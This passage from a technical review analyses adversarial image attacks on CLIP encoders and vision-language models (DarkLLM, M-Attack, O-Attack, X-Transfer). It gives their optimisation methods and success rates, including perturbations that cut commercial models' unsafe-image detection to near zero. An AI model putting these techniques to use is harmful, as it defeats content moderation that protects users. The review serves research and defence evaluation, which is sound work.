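With AnyAttack, the attacker must supply a picture of the target. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the picture with a written instruction, such as to make a VLM identify an image as a pair of stuffed bears. Sun works at Fudan, and the other authors include Xingjun Ma, Yu-Gang Jiang and AnyAttack's first author, Jiaming Zhang.

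DarkLLM is built on a small version of InternVL2.5, with about one or two billion parameters. Given an attack instruction, the model outputs a special control token. A small network converts the model's internal representation of that token into an attack embedding. A generator then enlarges a 3 by 3 grid of random noise step by step into a full-size perturbation. At each step, attention layers use the attack embedding to shape the pattern.

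For targeted attacks, Sun and colleagues trained DarkLLM on MSCOCO pairs. The caption goes into the instruction, and the matching photograph supplies the target embedding for the adversarial image. They used two CLIP models as surrogates, a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/14. DarkLLM can also produce untargeted perturbations and perturbations that stop a model from outlining objects in a picture. Each type of attack has its own control token and generator because, in joint training, the untargeted attacks improved faster and degraded the targeted ones. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the targeted generator first and froze it before adding the others.

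They tested targeted attacks on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16. The victim model wrote one caption for the adversarial image and another for the target image. A language model rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.3 counted as successes. The table includes M-Attack, which optimises a separate perturbation for each pair of carrier and target images.

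| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack, MSCOCO, two-way loss | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| AnyAttack, MSCOCO, cosine loss | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| AnyAttack, Flickr30k, two-way loss | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| AnyAttack, Flickr30k, cosine loss | 29% | 27% | 20% |
| DarkLLM, larger version | 67.7% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| M-Attack, two surrogates | 86% | 63% | 69% |

AnyAttack's results depend heavily on which version the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues recommended the cosine loss for captioning, but here the two-way loss works better on both datasets, possibly because the cosine loss never penalises perturbations for resembling one another, so they may become less specific to their targets. The MSCOCO version with the cosine loss did so badly that something else may also have gone wrong.

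DarkLLM's larger version beats the best AnyAttack variant on all three models in the table. The smaller version leads by only 1.5 points on GPT-5-mini and trails on Qwen3-VL-8B, at 49.5% against 56%. DarkLLM doesn't depend much on how the attacker words the target. With new, more detailed captions from another model, the larger version still succeeded on 57% to 68% of the images, depending on the victim model. M-Attack is still stronger with the same two surrogates, but it needs a new optimisation for each pair of images.

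Counting any similarity above 0.3 as a success is lenient, because the rating instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to different descriptions of the same general theme. On GPT-5-mini, the larger DarkLLM had an average similarity of 0.24 over all images. Even if every failure had scored zero, its successes could have averaged only about 0.41. Many of them were probably loose matches, such as descriptions of the right kind of scene with the wrong details.

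Sun and colleagues tested only two defences, changes to brightness and contrast. At the strongest setting, DarkLLM kept most of its effect on CLIP, though contrast changes reduced it moderately, and it still disrupted SAM, a model that outlines objects. These were untargeted attacks on open models, so the results are little evidence of how well a commercial VLM could be defended against a targeted attack. Brightness and contrast changes also leave the spatial pattern of a perturbation largely intact, so blurring the image or cleaning it with a generative model would be a harder test.

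### Attacks optimised for each image, and newer commercial models

M-Attack is a 2025 method from a different group. At each step, it takes one random crop each from the carrier and the target, then changes the carrier's pixels to bring the crops' embeddings closer together. Matching parts of the pictures tends to make the perturbation reproduce details of the target.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack is inefficient because the gradients from two crops of the carrier point in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlap heavily. They trace this to the fixed grid of patches in a ViT, since a small shift of the crop changes the contents of every patch. Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over ten crops per step, adds two pictures similar to the target, and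 uses CLIP surrogates with different patch sizes.

They tested the attacks on 100 pairs of images, again with a budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.3.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |

AnyAttack still has some effect on models released long after it, although it was trained on public encoders and never adapted to these newer models. The numbers are much lower under a stricter measure used by Zhao and colleagues, which requires a response to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target image. On GPT-6 Astra, AnyAttack met this standard for 5% of the images and M-Attack-V2 for 20%. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 8% and 48%.

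AnyAttack also changes the image more overall, although all the attacks have the same limit per pixel value. The average change was about 86% of that limit for AnyAttack and 48% for M-Attack. This is probably because AnyAttack's pattern has to override any carrier image.

AnyAttack did much worse in a second test. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of images and required a similarity above 0.5 for success. Across ten recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, AnyAttack's average success rate was 2.1%, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack, 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 and 77.1% for O-Attack, the paper's own method. O-Attack matches features from several late layers of the surrogates instead of only the last, and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during optimisation.

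The higher threshold explains only part of AnyAttack's sharp drop. Its average similarity, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.062 in this test. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it was between 0.18 and 0.25 for the best AnyAttack variant, and between 0.02 and 0.14 for the two variants with the cosine loss. Nie and colleagues may therefore have used a cosine variant, although the victim models and image pairs also differ. Like Zhao and colleagues, they were presenting a rival attack and had little reason to search for the strongest version of AnyAttack.

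The newer attacks also work under conditions closer to real use. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to detect unsafe images, such as pictures of violence. Without perturbation, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7%. With O-Attack's perturbations, these rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. This test includes the clean-image control that AnyAttack's commercial test lacked.

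Longer reasoning did not reliably protect models from attack. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes detected suspicious artefacts in a picture but still described the attacker's target. A possible explanation is that the perturbation has already distorted the visual features that the model reasons about.

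The strongest attacks, however, are slow. Nie and colleagues measured about 245 seconds per image for O-Attack and 283 for M-Attack-V2 on one RTX 4090 graphics card, whereas AnyAttack needs only one pass through its networks. An attacker with a few important images would choose one of the slower methods. AnyAttack and DarkLLM better suit someone who wants to alter thousands of images and can accept many failures.

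## X-Transfer: one perturbation for many CLIP encoders, and the defences tested

X-Transfer computes one perturbation that an attacker can add to any picture, whereas AnyAttack needs a new one for every target picture. Huang and colleagues use the term "super transferability" for a perturbation that transfers at once to new images, to datasets from other domains, to models the attacker has never used, and to tasks such as captioning that play no part in the optimisation. Earlier universal perturbations against CLIP met only some of these conditions. AdvCLIP, from 2023, worked across tasks, but the attacker needed the same encoder that the victim's developers had started from.

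### One objective for every encoder

The untargeted attack lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed image and the clean one. With $k$ surrogate encoders $f_1, \dots, f_k$, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over a set of ordinary images. The formula uses only image embeddings, so an encoder's architecture and training loss don't matter. Huang and colleagues average the losses and not the embeddings, because different encoders produce embeddings of different lengths.

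In the targeted version, the attacker picks a sentence $t$ and maximises the average of $\cos(f_i(x+\delta),\, g_i(t))$, where $g_i$ is the text encoder paired with $f_i$.

The optimisation makes one pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images, or about 1,250 steps. Each step moves the values in the pattern by 0.5 on the scale of 0 to 255 and clips them to a budget of 12.

### Choosing surrogates at each step

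As with any ensemble, every extra surrogate adds to the computation. X-Transfer therefore keeps a pool of $N$ encoders and uses only $k$ of them at each step. The selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the others. Each encoder gets the score

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

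where $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has picked encoder $i$ and $n$ is the total number of picks. The $k$ encoders with the highest scores take part in the next step.

The reward $R_i$ is a moving average of the encoder's loss. It is high when the encoder still gives clean and perturbed images similar embeddings, which means the attack has not yet fooled it. The square root is large for encoders the attack has rarely tried.

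Suppose the attack has made 100 picks. An encoder with a reward of 0.6 after 50 picks scores 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03. Another with a reward of 0.5 after 10 picks scores 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so it is picked first, although the attack has fooled it slightly better. This preference for rarely picked encoders fades during the run. With four picks per step from a pool of 16, the average encoder has about 313 picks by the end, and its square-root term has fallen to 0.23.

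In a targeted attack, high similarity means success, so the reward should have the opposite sign. Huang and colleagues explain that success should lower an encoder's priority in targeted attacks too, but they also write that the reward is the plain loss value for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Results on unseen encoders

Huang and colleagues built pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and used a quarter of the pool at each step. The smallest pool has four encoders each of ResNet, ConvNeXt (a newer CNN), ViT-B and ViT-L, and the larger pools add mostly ViTs. The researchers tested the attack on nine CLIP encoders outside the pools.

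The attack success rate (ASR) here is the relative drop in performance, $(s_{clean} - s_{adv})/s_{clean}$, where $s$ is the usual score for the task. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the ASR is 75%. Mistakes the model already makes on clean images therefore don't count as successes.

The main test, on eight datasets, was zero-shot classification, in which CLIP sorts images by category descriptions. The retrieval tests on MSCOCO measure how often the top result is correct. The table compares X-Transfer with C-PGC, the earlier attack with the highest average attack success rate (ASR) in classification.

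| Attack | Classification, average | ImageNet | Finding a caption | Finding an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | 51.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| X-Transfer's objective, one surrogate | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

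The average classification ASR combines very different results across datasets. With the largest pool, the ASR was 97.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, but 57.1% on STL-10. On CIFAR-10 it was 87.6%, which leaves the encoders close to random guessing. If a model that normally gets 90% right guessed among ten categories, it would get 10% right, for an ASR of 89%.

Doubling the pool from 16 to 32 adds 4.4 points to the average, and doubling it again to 64 adds 2.0. The larger pools are also less varied than their size suggests. The pool of 32, for example, contains three pairs of encoders, each pair saved one epoch apart in the same training run.

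Some victim encoders also closely resemble surrogates in the pools. One victim is an EVA02-E/14 encoder trained on the LAION-2B dataset, and the largest pool includes an enlarged variant trained on the same data. But five of the victims are OpenAI's original encoders, and no surrogate was trained on OpenAI's private training data. X-Transfer beat the earlier attacks on all nine victims, so its advantage doesn't depend on this resemblance.

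### How much the selection rule adds

The pool of 16 surrogates accounts for almost nine tenths of the 20.8 points that X-Transfer gains in average ASR over a single surrogate. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, picking surrogates from the pool at random raised the average ASR by 18.5 points, to 66.9%, and the full method added only 2.3 more. This doesn't support their conclusion that the reward is the main reason for X-Transfer's success.

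A simpler rule that uses the same reward but picks at random half the time reached 69.0%. This suggests that the reward helps a little, whichever rule uses it. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the 2.3 points is noise. Using MSCOCO instead of ImageNet for the optimisation lowered the ASR by 3.8 points, which they treat as minor.

A pool of surrogates helps only with a suitable objective. When Huang and colleagues combined their selection method and pool of 16 with the loss from ETU, an earlier attack designed for CLIP, the result averaged 48.2%, slightly less than ETU's 49.8% with one surrogate.

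The clearest benefit of using only a few surrogates per step is less computing time. The times below are for the pool of 16.

| Encoders used per step | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU days | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

Huang and colleagues expect computing time to be roughly proportional to $k/N$. The measured times follow this only loosely, partly because some encoders are slower than others. Using one encoder per step gave about the same ASR as using all 16, and took about seven hours of GPU time instead of eight days. Choosing encoders at random should save about as much time.

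When all 64 encoders were available, the attack mostly selected ViTs, including large ones trained on very large datasets. Perturbations from ResNet encoders transferred poorly to ViTs, while those from ViTs also worked on ResNets. ViTs are therefore probably the better starting point for an attacker with limited compute.

### Uneven effects on vision-language models

Huang and colleagues then added the same perturbations to the inputs of four VLMs. Here the ASR is the relative loss in CIDEr for captioning and in accuracy for visual question answering. The table shows results for the pool of 64.

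| Victim | MSCOCO captions | Flickr30k captions | OK-VQA questions | VizWiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP2 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The image encoder alone can't explain the differences. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same encoder, but BLIP2 lost more than twice as large a share of its MSCOCO score. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also share an encoder, but OpenFlamingo lost far more on captions. Image size may contribute, since Huang and colleagues had to stretch the 224-pixel pattern to 364 pixels for BLIP2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4. How each system connects its encoder to its language model probably matters too.

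A larger pool is not always better. On VizWiz, the pool of 32 beat the pool of 64 for all four VLMs. An older attack designed for ordinary classifiers reached 8.7% against MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz, more than any version of X-Transfer.

Huang and colleagues tested the targeted attack with ten target sentences. For classification, they added the target sentence to the list of categories and counted a success when CLIP chose it. With the largest pool, the success rate averaged 80.4% over the eight datasets and was 57.2% on ImageNet, where CLIP chooses between the target and 1,000 other categories.

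VLM responses often reflected the subject of the target sentence without repeating its wording. When the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, BLIP2 described a shark flying over a city. When the target was a threat to destroy all of the user's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags, which reflected the belongings but not the threat.

Targeted perturbations can also do more general damage than untargeted ones. On MSCOCO, they lowered OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score by 70.7% on average, compared with 53.3% for the untargeted pattern. They also did more damage than the untargeted pattern to LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, but not to BLIP2.

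### Buildings, lettering and cheese

Untargeted perturbations usually look like noise, but many of X-Transfer's look like buildings mixed with scraps of nonsensical text. The shapes become clearer as the pool grows. Huang and colleagues suspect these patterns come from CLIP's ability to blend concepts and from the web images in its training data.

Huang and colleagues tested the role of training data with four CLIP encoders that other developers had fine-tuned on aerial and satellite photographs. The resulting patterns resembled aerial imagery, whether the optimisation used ImageNet or aerial photographs. So the patterns seem to depend more on the surrogates' training data than on the images the attacker uses. Huang and colleagues can only speculate about why buildings in particular are so common, because nobody has fully described the contents of the large web datasets.

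CLIP's labels for the perturbed images have little to do with buildings. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of the perturbed CIFAR-100 images as rays. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, its most common label was "cheese factory", and on a food dataset its top three labels all involved cheese. Huang and colleagues conclude that people and models interpret the patterns very differently.

The captions suggest a smaller gap. In the published examples, VLMs repeatedly described perturbed landscapes as book or album covers, which is a reasonable way to describe a picture with lettering across it. The second most common label on ImageNet was similar, "dust jacket". The cheese labels may partly reflect the limited choice of categories in each dataset.

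### Later tests on other models and tasks

Sun and colleagues confirmed X-Transfer's strength on CLIP when they compared it with their own attack, DarkLLM. The 16-encoder version of X-Transfer averaged 76.5% across four CLIP encoders and seven datasets, the same as DarkLLM's untargeted attack. DarkLLM did better on retrieval. Its training also borrows X-Transfer's idea of using a large, varied pool of surrogates, with a different CLIP model on each GPU.

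X-Transfer had almost no effect on SAM2, a newer version of the object-outlining model SAM. It succeeded 2.2% to 5.1% of the time on three datasets, compared with 49.3% to 83.6% on CLIP in the same comparison. These rates are not directly comparable, because CLIP is scored on labels and SAM2 on outlines. A DarkLLM perturbation trained against both kinds of model reached 19% to 31% on SAM2, but its success on CLIP was lower.

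Attacks can transfer poorly even to a model derived from CLIP. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked a CLIP ResNet-50 and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from that model. They computed a separate perturbation for each image with a budget of 8 and, like Huang and colleagues, measured success by the relative loss of performance. Perturbations made on CLIP had a success rate of 99.8% on CLIP's retrieval task but only 15.8% on the detector. Those made on the detector had a success rate of 9.0% on CLIP.

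Optimising against both models at once didn't solve the problem, because the detector's gradients dominated. When Liu and colleagues attacked the detector first and then CLIP, the success rates were 78.8% on detection and 99.5% on retrieval. One perturbation can therefore disrupt both tasks, but this attack needed the detector as a surrogate. X-Transfer's evidence for transfer across tasks covers classification, retrieval, captioning and question answering, but not detecting or outlining objects.

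*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026), a newer attack on models that take several images at once, appears to outperform X-Transfer on VLMs by a wide margin. It trains universal perturbations through the language model, partly by increasing attention from the unperturbed parts of the input to the perturbed images. LAMP made Mantis-CLIP answer 73.4% of questions from the Mantis-Eval benchmark incorrectly, compared with 52.8% for X-Transfer. On captioning, the reported success rates were 72.6% for LAMP and 23.2% for X-Transfer.

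This comparison is unfair because LAMP made its perturbations using Mantis-CLIP, while X-Transfer attacked it as a black box. LAMP also scored 73.1% on LLaVA captions, which it had not trained on, against 29.6% for X-Transfer. But Ishmam and colleagues describe the captioning measure in two incompatible ways, once as CIDEr and once as similarity to the word "Unknown". The 29.6% also matches Huang and colleagues' original result exactly, so it may not come from a new test. LAMP may well be stronger on VLMs, but these numbers don't show by how much.

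In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the target sentence in targeted attacks with a target image. They compute one perturbation per target from fewer than 20 ordinary images. On images outside that set, their success rate was 23.7 points higher than the best universal baseline on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini 2.0. X-Transfer's objective accepts any target sentence. Huang and colleagues tested ten, which Lu and colleagues mistakenly criticise as a limit of the method.

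### Adversarially trained CLIP encoders

Huang and colleagues tested their perturbations on two adversarially trained CLIP encoders. TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed ImageNet images and their labels. FARE (Schlarmann et al., 2024) needs no labels and trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one. Both encoders were trained against perturbations with a budget of only 2.

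Huang and colleagues used two other kinds of perturbation besides the usual one, which limits the change to each pixel value. L2 perturbations have no such limit, but the optimisation penalises their overall size, so they can make large changes in a few places. An adversarial patch replaces part of the picture with a visible pattern, and the optimisation penalises the area it covers. The table shows the average ASR in zero-shot classification. For ordinary encoders, the average is over the nine victims, with the pool of 64.

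| Perturbation | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 12 per pixel value | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| L2 | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Adversarial training works well against the standard attack, even though the perturbation is six times as strong as those used in training. It also helps against L2 perturbations, especially for TeCoA. Huang and colleagues correctly describe both encoders as still vulnerable to these, but 27% is far below 90%. The training gives no protection against patches.

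The patch results are hard to interpret without knowing the patch's size. As the pool grew, Huang and colleagues also weakened the penalty on the patch's area, from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for 16 encoders to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for 32 and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for 64. On ordinary encoders, the ASR rose from 49.9% to 55.9% and then to 96.0%. A larger patch could explain much of that last increase, since a patch that covers the object would defeat any classifier. Huang and colleagues similarly relaxed the L2 penalty, so neither series shows the effect of pool size alone.

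The good results against the standard attack need some caution because all the surrogates were ordinary encoders, and a universal pattern is easier to resist than one optimised for each image. Attackers could create a harder test by adding FARE and TeCoA to the surrogate pool.

Huang and colleagues note, however, that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images and takes a lot of compute on web-scale data. They don't give the clean accuracy of the two defended encoders, and ASR as they define it doesn't reflect any such loss. Suppose an ordinary encoder has 80% accuracy on clean images and an ASR of 75%, while a defended one has 60% accuracy and an ASR of 10%. The defended encoder is much more accurate under attack, at 54% against 20%, but 20 points less accurate on clean images.

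Evidence on other defences against X-Transfer is weak. Ishmam and colleagues report success rates of 56.33% and 20.21% for X-Transfer under two defences, but they give the same numbers for a different attack elsewhere in the paper. Both defences are designed for query attacks, not transfer attacks. A more promising defence might be to search incoming images for the perturbation, since a universal perturbation is the same in every image. The operator would need a copy of it, and an attacker could respond by computing a new one.

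### Publishing the perturbations

Huang and colleagues released their perturbations, along with those of the earlier attacks they tested, as an open collection called X-TransferBench. It includes evaluation scripts, and a user can perturb a batch of images with three lines of code. Because the perturbations are already computed, testing a new model requires no optimisation or surrogate models.

The X-Transfer paper argues that the benefits of publication far outweigh the risks, because exposing the weakness encourages developers to build defences before CLIP encoders and VLMs become common in safety-critical systems. Releasing the perturbations also helps attackers, who no longer need a GPU or any knowledge of the method. The added risk is probably modest for someone who could already make a new perturbation with seven hours of GPU time, but larger for people who couldn't. Defenders also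 get exact copies of the released perturbations, which makes those particular ones easier to detect.
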